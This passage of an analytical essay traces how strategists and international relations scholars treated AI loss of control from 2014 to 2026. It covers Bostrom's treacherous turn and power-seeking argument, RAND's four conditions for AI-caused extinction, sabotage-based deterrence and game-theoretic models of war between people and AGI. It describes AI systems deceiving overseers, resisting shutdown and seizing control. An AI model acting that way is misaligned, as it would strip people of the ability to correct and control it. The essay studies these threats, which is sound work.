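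The most original part of Zweibelson's diagnosis concerns the theory of war. Officers usually distinguish three ways to divide decisions between a person and a machine. With a human "in the loop", the machine waits for approval. With a human "on the loop", it acts by itself but a person can interrupt, as when a base's defences fire automatically at incoming rockets but pause if they detect something as large as an aircraft. With a human "out of the loop", it acts without supervision. Zweibelson adds a person "behind the loop", who is formally in charge but too slow to follow the machine, and people "under the loop", for whom the machine makes all the important decisions.

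Zweibelson argued in 2026 that Western military thought has no place for these last two arrangements. In his account, theorists accept that technology can change the *character* of war, meaning how people fight, but hold that its *nature*, a political contest between humans, stays the same. A machine with its own aims does not fit this scheme, so they treat it as a new kind of tool. Official doctrine partly supports him. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, an article from Marine Corps University, quotes the Marines' manual *Warfighting*, which states that a military decision "is not merely a mathematical computation" and needs human experience and creativity.

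The same article also weakens his argument, because it discusses "hyperwar", in which human decisions may be almost entirely absent, and reports that practitioners and scholars are concerned about it. Kahn and Adams had learned the same theory as everybody else and still considered machines that escape human direction, so the theory did not prevent people from thinking about the subject, though it may have made it awkward.

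Another witness described enthusiasm rather than the laughter Zweibelson reported. *Limits to Automated & AI-Controlled Military Systems* calls for human control, and its author recalls a "techno-philosophy" that was "gaining unquestioned adherents" at a war game sponsored by the Office of the Secretary of Defense. If this impression is right, some officials wanted more delegation to machines and had little reason to commission a study of how it might go wrong.

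Zweibelson is an advocate for the subject, which may bias his account. He had criticised mechanical military planning for years before he wrote about AI, so his explanation may predate his work on AI. In 2026 he sorted opinion into "boomers", who deny where AI is going, "doomers", who expect catastrophe, and "groomers", who want to prepare people to use it carefully. These labels discourage a fair hearing for the first group. He also wrote that one in three experts in a 2012–13 poll believed AI would harm or eliminate humanity. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who ran the poll, had instead reported that the experts, on average, put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at about one in three.

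In 2023 Zweibelson wrote that general AI was "decades away, if ever possible", but in February 2026 he expected it within a decade or less. He wrote in 2026 that strategists could "chortle and snort" at AI futurists "until only recently". A strategist who ignored the subject in 2022 was assuming roughly the timetable that Zweibelson published a year later.

### States, enemies and extinction

Scholars of international relations have offered explanations that depend less on military culture. Xiao (2021), in *International cooperation against existential risks*, blames theories that centre on states. She argues that her colleagues define national interests narrowly, as short-term security and prosperity, and play down actors other than governments. This approach leaves no one studying a threat that faces all states at once and comes from something other than a state.

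Some people who defend autonomous weapons hold a version of this view. E-International Relations' *The Peloponnesian War and Killer Robots* summarises the position of realists, who explain world politics by competition for power, as "killer robots are not a security threat, our enemies are." On this view, a country that refuses to build such weapons risks a "robotics gap". Vinge had used almost the same reasoning to explain why nobody would stop, but he saw the competition itself as the danger.

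A focus on states does not fully explain why strategists ignored machine takeover, because they took up other threats that did not come from states. The UN Security Council debated AIDS in January 2000, and terrorism dominated security analysis after September 2001. By then, many scholars had widened the field in the way Walt had warned against. But analysts could count the deaths from AIDS and terrorism and trace how the danger spread, and they had no such evidence for machine takeover.

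The focus on states can even lead a scholar towards the subject of machine takeover. Brian Wong's *Why Existential Risks Matter in International Relations*, published by E-International Relations in 2022, described students of existential risk and students of international relations as "fundamentally disjointed". Wong attributes this to neglect and does not think that the discipline's theories rule the subject out. His discussion of AI starts with the rivalry between the United States and China, which he expects to weaken safeguards on both sides. He turns to a machine whose preferences diverge from human interests only after that, so a conventional realist could accept most of his argument.

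Mitchell (2017) looks for a deeper cause in *Is IR going extinct?*, arguing that international relations has no framework for extinction and treats it as a "superlative of death", a very large number of deaths. She considers this a category mistake because extinction also removes everyone who might have lived and everything that made survival meaningful. She writes about extinction in general, including that of other species, rather than machines in particular.

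Mitchell may be right about the philosophy, but strategists discussed nuclear war and nuclear winter without it. Kahn rejected the Doomsday Machine without a theory of extinction. Mitchell's argument is more useful for takeovers in which nobody dies. An analyst who measures danger in casualties would find no danger to Butler's contented domestic animals or to the population in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict". This helps explain why dependence received less attention than delegation.

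### Killer robots and the cinema

Many people who write about machine takeover suspect that *The Terminator* and similar films made the subject impossible for serious analysts to discuss. The political scientist Charli Carpenter had a chance to study this after a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in 2013. The campaign, whose name alone could have made officials laugh, wanted a ban on weapons that select and attack targets without human control.

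Carpenter (2016), in *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, complained that scholars often asserted a link between popular culture and global policy but seldom observed one. She interviewed leading campaigners and attended their events. This method can show how participants use science fiction, but not whether governments would have behaved differently without the films, because there is no similar campaign without such films to compare.

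Carpenter reports in *Friday Nerd Blegging* that journalists and independent bloggers did most of the "sci-fi framing", while the campaign's own organisations did little. The campaigners made legal, moral and practical arguments and asked for "meaningful human control" over targeting. Good Authority's *The Skynet Factor* recounts that newspapers illustrated their reports with Terminators when delegates from 87 countries discussed the weapons at the United Nations in Geneva in May 2014. Some critics of the campaign also used the films. One expert began his presentation with a picture from *Terminator 2* and promised to be objective, which suggested that the other side was not.

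Carpenter also noticed that jokes about science fiction could ease tension in an argument and remind opponents that they had watched the same films. Such laughter keeps a discussion going. Zweibelson took officers' chuckles as a sign that they had dismissed the subject, but an observer cannot tell from a chuckle whether someone is dismissing a subject or easing tension. He would need to know what the officers did next, and he reports only that they moved on to more immediate matters.

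Public fears of autonomous weapons do not seem to depend on what a campaign against them is called. In a 2013 survey of about a thousand Americans, 55 per cent opposed such weapons. Carpenter asked some respondents about a "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" and others about a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons", and support was the same. She concluded that the organisations were drawing on an existing worry rather than creating one. Carpenter (2013), in *Beyond Robopocalypticism*, also doubted that films had created the worry, since American television and cinema also offer many friendly or law-abiding robots. She asked instead why people kept choosing the stories about uprisings, and suspected that they were already uneasy about machines that kill.

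In "Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact? Yes and No", published in International Studies Quarterly in 2018, Kevin Young and Carpenter tested the influence of films more directly with a survey experiment. They asked Americans which films about frightening armed machines they had seen and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Some respondents, chosen at random, were reminded of popular culture before giving their opinion. People who had watched more of the films were more opposed to the weapons, and the reminder mainly affected those who already knew the films well.

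Young and Carpenter assigned the reminder at random, so a difference between the groups is good evidence that the reminder caused it. The link between distrust and twenty years of filmgoing is weaker evidence of cause, because they could not assign filmgoing at random. People who distrust armed machines may choose films that confirm their distrust, or a third trait, such as an interest in technology, may lead to both.

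This evidence concerns campaigners, diplomats and the general public, not strategists. It does show that a subject could reach the agenda despite its association with science fiction. The 87 governments attended a meeting on killer robots despite the Terminators in the newspapers. But they discussed whether a weapon should select its own targets, which is a question about delegation rather than takeover. *Hedging a Hybrid Space of Fact and Fiction*, the introduction to a book on these weapons, argues that ethical debates help determine what politicians, journalists and researchers understand such a weapon to be. If so, the films may have narrowed the discussion by keeping attention on robots that hunt people and away from software that advises a government.

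Singer's later career suggests that military readers did not object to fiction as such. In 2015 he and August Cole published *Ghost Fleet*, a novel in which China attacks the United States and occupies Hawaii. Officers read it eagerly and invited Singer and Cole to brief them. Like Chesney's story, it had a state enemy, a near-future setting and weapons that a government could buy.

### The unfamiliar and the unproven

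In his 1962 foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's history of the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling warned that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A contingency that nobody has studied looks strange and therefore seems unlikely, so planners see no need to study it. The reasoning is circular, so experience does not correct it until the event occurs.

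Schelling's description fits much of the behaviour in this history. RAND's panels had estimated dates for intelligent machines but did not use them in thinking about war. Machine takeover was familiar in the ordinary sense, though, since by 1991 most American officers had probably seen it at the cinema. They lacked professional familiarity with it, such as through a war game, a staff paper or a colleague who worked on it. Schelling's point also does not show which strange contingencies are worth studying, since an invasion from space is unfamiliar too and planners can reasonably ignore it.

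A simpler defence of the strategists is that AI researchers had repeatedly promised thinking machines and failed to deliver them, so there was nothing to analyse. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The experts in RAND's survey had been nearly as hopeful. Britain cut funding for AI research in the 1970s after the mathematician James Lighthill reported that it had produced little of practical value. Japan's ten-year project to build intelligent computers ended in 1992 without reaching its most ambitious goals. In March 2004 DARPA offered a million dollars for a vehicle that could drive itself about 140 miles across the Mojave Desert, and the best one covered about seven miles.

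A strategist who read Vinge or Joy in 2004 would have had no system to test, no foreign programme to watch and no incident to investigate. Studying a threat also takes staff and money, and the United States was then fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The comparison with early nuclear strategy supports this defence more than it weakens it. One objection is that the early nuclear strategists had no nuclear war to study either, but they knew what the bomb had done to two cities, and physicists could calculate what a larger one would do. Before 1945 hardly any strategist wrote about atomic weapons, although Wells had described them in 1914, and few historians blame strategists for that.

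Failed forecasts were a poor reason to dismiss takeover, because they were evidence about dates. Simon's forecast that machines would be able to do any human work by 1985 was wrong, which was a reason to distrust the next confident date, but it did not show that machines would never reach that level. Decisions about how much to spend on precautions still had to be made. A single analyst could have reported every few years on what machines could do and which safeguards would take longest to prepare. Good had proposed an association for a similar purpose in 1970.

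The defence also does not cover delegation, because analysts had real cases to examine. In March and April 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy fighter, killing three airmen. The computer mistook the Tornado for an enemy missile, and the Patriot crew had little time to judge whether it was right. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the system operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. Adams had described something close to this two years before the shootdowns.

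Officials treated the deaths as a problem of identification, training and equipment. That problem did need fixing, and they could fix it without a theory of machine takeover. But because they treated each case separately, nobody had to ask Adams's larger question of whether faster weapons would keep leaving operators with no choice but to trust the software.

Failed forecasts are enough to explain why strategists gave machine revolt and succession a low priority until about 2012, when machine learning began to improve rapidly. They do not explain why the predictions drew chuckles, since a low-priority question calls for a short answer, not ridicule. They also do not explain why a retired officer's warning in the army's own journal led to so little further work on delegation to machines.

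### What publication counts show

Most of these explanations assume that strategists and people who worried about takeover did not read one another. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of this gap so far, although it maps research on catastrophes that could kill a large part of humanity or end it, rather than strategic studies. On 3 July 2024 the researchers searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and found 3,437 documents that used the phrase "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk".

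The researchers then used *bibliographic coupling*, which treats two documents as similar if their reference lists overlap. A shared reference to a little-known report links two articles more strongly than a shared reference to a book that hundreds of others cite, because the method divides the weight of each reference by the number of times it appears in the whole collection. A program grouped the linked documents into clusters. The researchers then read titles and abstracts and removed clusters on unrelated subjects, such as the "existential risk" that an illness poses to one patient. This left 1,105 documents in ten clusters.

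One of the ten clusters is about artificial intelligence. The others cover the foundations of the field, climate change, governance, pandemics, transhumanism, food security, risk management, reasoning about risk, and biotechnology. None is about war. Output grew from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, and about a quarter of each year's publications concern AI. Jehn and his colleagues found no document that explicitly examined great-power conflict as a global catastrophic risk, and they recommended closer ties with international relations.

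There are a few connections, such as a 2022 paper in the AI cluster by Matthijs Maas and others on military AI as an existential risk. About half of the documents the search found had no connection to the main group, including a book on existential risk in peace and conflict studies.

Nuclear war, the central subject of strategic studies since 1945, has no cluster either, so the lack of one is weak evidence that strategists excluded machine takeover. Jehn and colleagues found that most research on nuclear war has no bibliographic link to the literature on catastrophic risk, and they suggest that nuclear specialists already had their own field before the newer terms appeared. The two groups of scholars fail to cite each other even on a danger that both take seriously, and an aversion to thinking machines cannot be the main reason for that. They work in different departments and publish in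 different places. The newer group is probably responsible for some of the distance, since it could have cited nuclear strategists and seldom did.

The study cannot provide evidence about earlier decades. Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in 2002, and "global catastrophic risk" became common only after 2008, so a search for these phrases would miss Wiener, Kahn and Adams. Shared references also show what scholars read, but not what they concluded. A catalogue would not show that a strategist had considered machine takeover carefully and decided against writing about it, or had written a classified paper on it.

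Nobody appears to have published a count of articles in security journals, which would test the exclusion more directly. The nearest figure comes from Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson, who searched the United Nations digital library for mentions of dangers to human existence. Jehn and colleagues report that 69 per cent of the mentions concerned nuclear war and that other hazards hardly appeared. This measures what diplomats talk about, and they may have had good reason to focus on weapons that already existed.

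Such a count would need carefully chosen search terms. The title of Adams's article contains none of the words "machine", "robot", "computer" or "artificial intelligence", so a search of titles for those words would miss the clearest warning that a strategic journal published in these years. A search for "autonomous" would return hundreds of articles about drones that never mention a loss of control. Somebody would have to read the articles and apply a test, like the one used here, for takeover discussed under another name.

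Relevant publications can also be hard for strategists to find. Jehn and his colleagues point out that much of the technical work on artificial general intelligence appears on websites such as the AI Alignment Forum, and only a small fraction reaches academic journals. An analyst who searched the usual journals in 2010 for reasons to worry about machines would have found work by Adams and some philosophers, along with a great deal about drones.

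## Researchers bring loss of control into security studies, 2014 to 2026

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in 2014. Parts of the book dealt with subjects strategists already knew, such as arms races, preventive war and the years when only the United States had atomic bombs. Bostrom also explained, as fiction rarely had, why a machine might take control from people without hating them, fearing them or wanting to rule.

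### Why a machine might seek power

Bostrom first argued that a system could be extremely good at planning and still have a goal that people would find pointless, such as making as many paperclips as possible. He then argued that a few intermediate aims help with almost any final goal. A paperclip maker has a reason to stay on, because it can't make more paperclips if people switch it off. It also has reasons to stop anyone from changing its goal, to become more intelligent, and to acquire metal, energy and money. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008.

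A system that understood its position would have a reason to cooperate while people could still correct it, and to resist only when resistance would succeed. Bostrom called the switch from cooperation to resistance a "treacherous turn". If he was right, years of good behaviour would do little to prove that a system was safe. He also asked whether one project could get far enough ahead to gain a "decisive strategic advantage", enough to dominate the world. He thought this more likely if machines improved themselves as quickly as Good had imagined.

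Čapek's Radius says he wants to be master over people, and Skynet decides that people are a threat. Bostrom's paperclip maker has nothing against people, but they use materials and energy that could go into making paperclips. Bostrom argues that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to survive, so nobody has to build in the will to survive that Singer had listed among his conditions for a robot revolt.

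Scholars of international relations had a similar argument. Neorealists hold that states seek power because no higher authority will protect them. A neorealist can therefore predict that a government will arm without knowing whether it is communist or democratic. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that the usual reasons for expecting advanced AI to seek power resemble this theory. By the same reasoning, an analyst could worry about a powerful machine without knowing its goals.

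However, a system will not necessarily seek power just because power would be useful to it. It would have to pursue its goal over long periods and judge that the gain was worth the risk of discovery. A machine told to make a hundred paperclips and stop has much less to gain from seizing a factory than one told to make as many as it can. Rendall and colleagues quote a 2023 review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

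### The first entries, 2017 to 2019

Lieutenant Colonel Patrick Sullivan, a student at the US Army War College, made an early military appeal to take the danger seriously. His article, "A.I. & the Art of (Machine) War", appeared in War Room, the college's online journal. It almost certainly dates from 2017, since it mentions "former President Obama" and describes Sullivan as a member of that year's class. Sullivan wanted the threat from AI to become a permanent part of national security and military strategy. The article carries a notice that his views were his own and not necessarily those of the army or the government.

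Sullivan argued from five premises: superintelligent AI is realistic, its makers will develop it without limits, they will work outside the defence industry, their interests will differ from those of the United States, and the result could destroy humanity. He argued that a machine could do this without malice. It might compete with people for resources while pursuing a harmless goal, as in an example he borrowed from Elon Musk of a strawberry-picking robot that would turn the whole world into strawberry fields. It might also interpret a single human action as a danger to itself.

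Sullivan's third premise has held up well, since private companies built the leading systems. His second is the weakest. He claimed that nobody can control the point at which a machine begins to improve itself without limit, because this event is "unintended" by definition, but a definition cannot determine what engineers will be able to do. His strategy also lacked detail. He asked for a definition of the risks, as much control over AI applications as possible and hedges against hostile AI, but did not name an office, a budget or a first step.

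Kenneth Payne (2018), who taught at King's College London, compared AI with nuclear weapons in *Survival*, a leading strategic journal, and called the strategic literature on AI "sparse". In his view, people still made strategy after nuclear weapons were invented, and fear, pride and bias still shaped their decisions. He thought AI might change this, because a machine would make strategic judgments without human psychology.

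Payne gave one sentence to AGI with incompatible goals of its own, which he called a distant spectre. He wrote much more about machines that serve their owners badly. He argued that people often discover what they want only after fighting has started. A machine told beforehand to protect its country's credibility might go on escalating after its government had changed its mind. It would have to choose between what its owners wanted at first, what they want now and what they may want later. Wiener had made much the same point about war games in 1960, but Payne made it in a journal that strategists read.

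Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, used the words "loss of control" in the subtitle of "Technology Roulette", a 2018 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argued that military superiority is not the same as safety, because armed forces that rush complex and secret technologies into service increase the risk of accidents, sabotage and unexpected interactions. The harm may spread far beyond the country that caused it. He doubted that a human in the loop would offer much protection, since that person would depend on the machine for information. He wanted rivals as well as allies to plan together for such failures. His report also covered engineered pathogens and computer viruses, and by "loss of control" he meant an owner losing control of a dangerous product.

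The same year, Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of RAND asked how AI might affect the risk of nuclear war by 2040. Their workshops brought specialists in AI and nuclear security together, unlike RAND's 1964 survey, which used separate panels. Geist and Lohn worried most that AI might help a country find its enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers. A government that feared losing its power to retaliate might build more weapons or fire first in a crisis, even if the AI worked less well than the government believed. They treated superintelligence as an extreme possibility and based their conclusions on much more limited systems.

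Official documents could be narrower still. A 2019 article from NDU Press, the publisher of the US National Defense University, criticized a Congressional Research Service report on such systems. According to the article, the report raised some legal and personnel matters but otherwise gave no sign that adding the systems to ground units too early might be catastrophic.

### RAND tests the extinction claim

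In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Two months earlier, an open letter had asked laboratories to pause their largest experiments, according to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them?* RAND's own experts disagreed about the danger. The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet* reported a panel discussion in which two of them cited humanity's long record of recovery, while two others thought AI threatened humanity's future and could damage it without killing everyone.

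Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, proposed a study to test the claim that AI could cause human extinction. He explained the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They set a demanding standard for extinction, because a few thousand survivors might be enough to revive the species.

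*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025, concluded that an AI could not cause human extinction through nuclear war. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, people are too numerous and too scattered for the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter to kill them all.

Disease was harder to rule out as a cause of extinction. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. A combination of pathogens might kill almost everyone it reached, but the AI would then have to find the communities that had isolated themselves. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the team could not decide whether disease was a likely extinction risk and could not exclude it.

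The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. Industry can make greenhouse gases that last for hundreds or thousands of years and are far more powerful than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons of them could make the whole earth uninhabitable, whereas people could survive warming from carbon dioxide by moving towards the poles. RAND called this a true extinction threat and said it might falsify the hypothesis, but added that AI's part in such a plan was unclear.

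The team concluded that an AI would need four things to succeed in any of these ways:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
2. control over key physical systems, such as chemical plants or weapons;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough;
4. the ability to keep working after the people who maintain it have died.

Vermeer thought it plausible that somebody could create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposed halting AI development, because people value its benefits. He preferred to reduce nuclear arsenals, restrict the dangerous gases, watch for pandemics and pay for AI safety research.

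RAND's method has the advantage of being more specific than most writing about takeover. Vermeer's team asked how many tonnes of gas extinction would require and who would repair the power stations. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) observes that discussions of a sudden loss of control tend to produce few concrete scenarios or risk models. They often go straight from a superintelligent machine to human extinction.

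But people can lose control without dying, as they do in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict". Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objected that an AI already in control would not need to hurry, since it would have almost unlimited time to carry out any plan. RAND could fairly answer that it had set out to study only extinction. The objection still weakens the third condition, because an AI has to deceive people only while they can stop it.

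The first condition is also open to dispute. RAND argued that nobody could make so much gas by accident, because the work would have to be hidden from human observers. This again assumes that people are in charge. A machine that ran the world's factories for some other purpose could ruin the atmosphere as a by-product and would have nobody to hide from. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that catastrophe requires neither hostility nor intent to harm, and they count permanent loss of human power as a catastrophe. The RAND study is good evidence that killing everyone would be very difficult, but much weaker evidence about whether people would stay in control.

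Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) mentions a later RAND report that set out nine strategies for mitigation.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, described loss of control in terms of deterrence. Dan Hendrycks wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks directed the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 statement. The three proposed a doctrine called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, and claimed that it already described the great powers' position.

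Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that if one state came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would have a reason to stop the project. The state might be able to dominate them if it kept control of the machine, and they would suffer along with everyone else if it lost control. Rivals would also have the means to stop it, because large data centres are hard to hide and need enormous amounts of power and cooling. They could begin with espionage and quiet sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the buildings. In the three writers' view, a government that expected this would not try to win the race. They also wanted governments to make the threat clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would be less likely to grow into a general war.

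The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but the two doctrines work differently. Payne had distinguished deterrence by punishment, which threatens to make an attacker suffer, from deterrence by denial, which prevents him from getting what he wants. Nuclear deterrence relies mainly on punishment after an unmistakable event, whereas sabotage is a form of denial. The saboteur must act before the other side succeeds, using whatever his spies can tell him.

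This makes the doctrine fragile. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than aircraft or missiles, and that estimates of what a system can do are imprecise and often wrong. A rival could therefore attack a harmless computing project by moving too early, or move too late to deter anything. It is also unclear whether a cyberattack could stop a well-protected programme. Bombing data centres would mean war between the United States and China, both nuclear-armed. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war over activity that seemed harmless, but they note that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in 1962 to get missiles out of Cuba.

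They add that policymakers without experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. Their disbelief may lead governments to neglect the danger of losing control, but it may also make them less willing to start a preventive war. Persuading governments that superintelligence is near could therefore make them more careful with their own machines but also more likely to attack one another preventively.

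Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had cited the danger as a reason to move quickly. In 2024 he wrote that the United States should stay well ahead so that it could use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that a race leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes joint work with China harder. They doubt that China was racing at all. They favour cooperation on alignment, the work of making an AI's goals match those its makers intended, which would help whoever developed advanced AI first.

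Both works describe machines as a danger, but in *Superintelligence Strategy* only states threaten and strike, and loss of control is one of the things they fear. Rendall and colleagues also consider the machine as a participant. People might fear that an AI was about to gain the upper hand, and the AI might expect them to shut it down, so each could have a reason to strike first even if both preferred to cooperate.

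### A bargain between people and machines

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments fight when war destroys things they could have divided. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* summarises his two main answers. Each side has private information about its strength and a reason to misrepresent it, and neither can be sure the other will keep an agreement.

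Simon Goldstein (2025), a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, applied this theory to conflict between people and AGI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* He concluded that both problems would be especially likely.

A government and an AI system both want a group of data centres that yields 100 units of value a year. In a fight, the government would have an 80 per cent chance of winning, and each side would lose 10 units by fighting, whoever won. A fight is therefore worth 70 units to the government (80 minus 10) and 10 to the AI (20 minus 10). Any peaceful division that gives the AI more than 10 units and less than 30 is better for both of them.

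Now suppose that the AI's real chance is 50 per cent and only the AI knows it. It expects 40 from a fight and will refuse anything less. The government still believes that a fight would bring it 70, so it offers no more than 30, and they fight. If the government had known the true odds, it would have offered up to 60. The AI could announce its strength, but a weak system would make the same announcement. Goldstein expected such mistakes because AI capabilities are difficult to measure, people cannot read a system's reasoning from its workings, and people and machines analyse information differently.

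The other problem can cause a war even when both sides know the odds. Suppose they will divide the data centres this year and again next year, and the winner of a war keeps all of them for both years. The AI has a 20 per cent chance of winning now, but an upgrade will raise that chance to 70 per cent next year.

| Course of events | Government's total over two years | AI's total over two years |
|---|---|---|
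| War this year | 150 | 30 |
| Peace this year, with the AI giving up everything until its upgrade | At most 140 | At least 60 |
| An agreement, impossible to break, that gives the AI 40 in all | 160 | 40 |

If the government goes to war this year, it has an 80 per cent chance of getting 200 and loses 10 by fighting, so it can expect 150. If it waits, it can get the full 100 this year but no more than 40 next year, when the upgraded AI will be able to get 60 by fighting. Waiting therefore gives the government at most 140, so it attacks at once. An unbreakable agreement would have been better for both, but nothing can make the AI keep to it after the upgrade.

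One of Goldstein's remedies is to cap improvements in AI capabilities, and the example shows why that might work. If a limit kept the AI's chance next year to 50 per cent, the government could hope for 60 next year and 160 in all, so it would have no reason to attack. Any limit below 60 per cent would be enough, but the government would have to be sure that the limit was real.

Goldstein also thought that people and machines might lack what Schelling called focal points, which are obvious stopping places that each side expects the other to recognise. Human enemies have often treated a river or the first use of nuclear weapons as such a limit. To reduce the risk of war, he proposed measuring capabilities better, designing AI systems to resemble people, and giving AI systems a place in democratic institutions. The last proposal might avoid a war by giving machines part of the control that people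 feared losing.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) reaches a similar result with a simpler game. People choose to trust an AGI or strike first, and the AGI chooses to cooperate or fight. If the AGI would lose by seizing control, peace and conflict are both stable outcomes, and which one occurs depends on the players' expectations. If it would gain or break even, only conflict is stable.

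When Goldstein introduced the paper on LessWrong, an online forum, one reader objected that people cannot negotiate with a hurricane, which was how he had always pictured an AI catastrophe. He compared negotiation to ants making terms with humans. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) offers a partial answer. Bargaining theory can apply when nobody talks, as long as the AI affects people through what it produces and the resources it uses.

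The objection is stronger when the two sides are very unequal. If the government's chance of winning falls to 10 per cent, a fight is worth nothing to it (10 minus 10), so it would have no reason to resist if the AI took all the data centres. The theory then predicts peace, but that peace is a machine takeover by the definition used here. A low risk of war is therefore poor evidence that people are still in control.

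People would do better if the AI depended on them. Suppose the AI still has a 90 per cent chance of winning, but losing its human technicians would raise the damage it suffers by fighting from 10 to 60. It would then accept as little as 30, which could leave the government with 70. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* quotes the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who hopes that people will keep their bargaining power because they remain indispensable. Butler promised the same in his letter of 1863, and RAND's fourth condition depends on it too. The protection lasts only until machines can do the technicians' work.

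### Normal technology, film plots and human misuse

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected the idea that superintelligence is a separate kind of danger. In "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, they compared AI with electricity and the internet. They argued that new methods may appear quickly, but companies and public bodies take decades to reorganise around them, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguished intelligence from power, the ability to change the world. In their view, an intelligent system has only the power that people and institutions allow it, and they can limit that power with audits, restricted access and automatic cut-offs. They argued that nobody would put an AI built to make paperclips in charge of the economy before it had proved reliable in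 less important work.

This is a better reply to Bostrom than Samuel's claim that a machine has no will, because it would hold even if machines did seek power. It also leads to different policies. Narayanan and Kapoor preferred making society more resilient and warned that attempts to keep AI in a few hands would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on two assumptions that security analysts have reason to question. The first is that a system's record of good behaviour is evidence of how it will behave later, but Rendall and colleagues report that advanced systems can often tell when people are testing them and sometimes act differently as a result. The second is that institutions will wait for proof. A hospital or a bank may do so, but Adams had argued that armies under pressure from an enemy would not, and the Patriot shootdowns of 2003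 support him. Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis because of its secrecy and special dynamics. Their argument is therefore stronger against predictions that machines will take control through the civilian economy than against predictions that they will do so through delegation in war.

Critics also say that discussion of machine takeover still follows the plots of films. Sullivan's article supports this criticism, since he opened with *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* and cited *Ex Machina* and the television series *Westworld* on whether a machine could talk its way out of confinement. Screenwriters decide whether such fictional escapes succeed, so they are not evidence of what a real machine could do.

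Sceptics have borrowed from films too. Payne dismissed the prospect of a malign machine like HAL or the Terminator, and cited *WarGames* as a story about a superintelligence that wants to oppose humans, although the computer in that film is only playing the game it was given. Vermeer wrote of a "superevil AI", and the first of RAND's conditions, a machine that sets out to exterminate people, is closer to *The Terminator* than to anything Bostrom's argument requires. The comparison with films is a fair criticism of arguments that assume a hateful machine, but not of those, like Bostrom's, that assume only a badly chosen goal.

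Fearon made a related objection, asking how anyone can usefully define something that, by assumption, nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that viruses were also hard to conceive of before modern medicine. Their reply repeats Schelling's warning about the unfamiliar, and neither can show how large the danger is.

Another objection is that talk of rogue machines distracts people from what governments, criminals and companies will do with obedient ones. FAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a briefing for US policymakers, lists risks that people create and AI makes worse, such as large-scale cyberattacks, false media and the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

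The two concerns overlap more than the objection suggests. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) describes accidents and misuse as one of the two main routes to extinction in the literature. In 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain and the United States. They found that reading about existential risk from AI did not make people less worried about AI's immediate harms. The experiments measured public concern, so they cannot show how a ministry divides its budget or how an analyst divides her time.

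Some precautions guard against both dangers, as Vermeer pointed out in his defence of safety research, but others help with only one. Restricting access to a powerful model keeps it away from terrorists, but doesn't help if a careful owner has misjudged the model's goals. Analysts do have to choose between the dangers when they consider such measures, and the objection is then a reasonable argument about priorities.

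### Adversary or weapon

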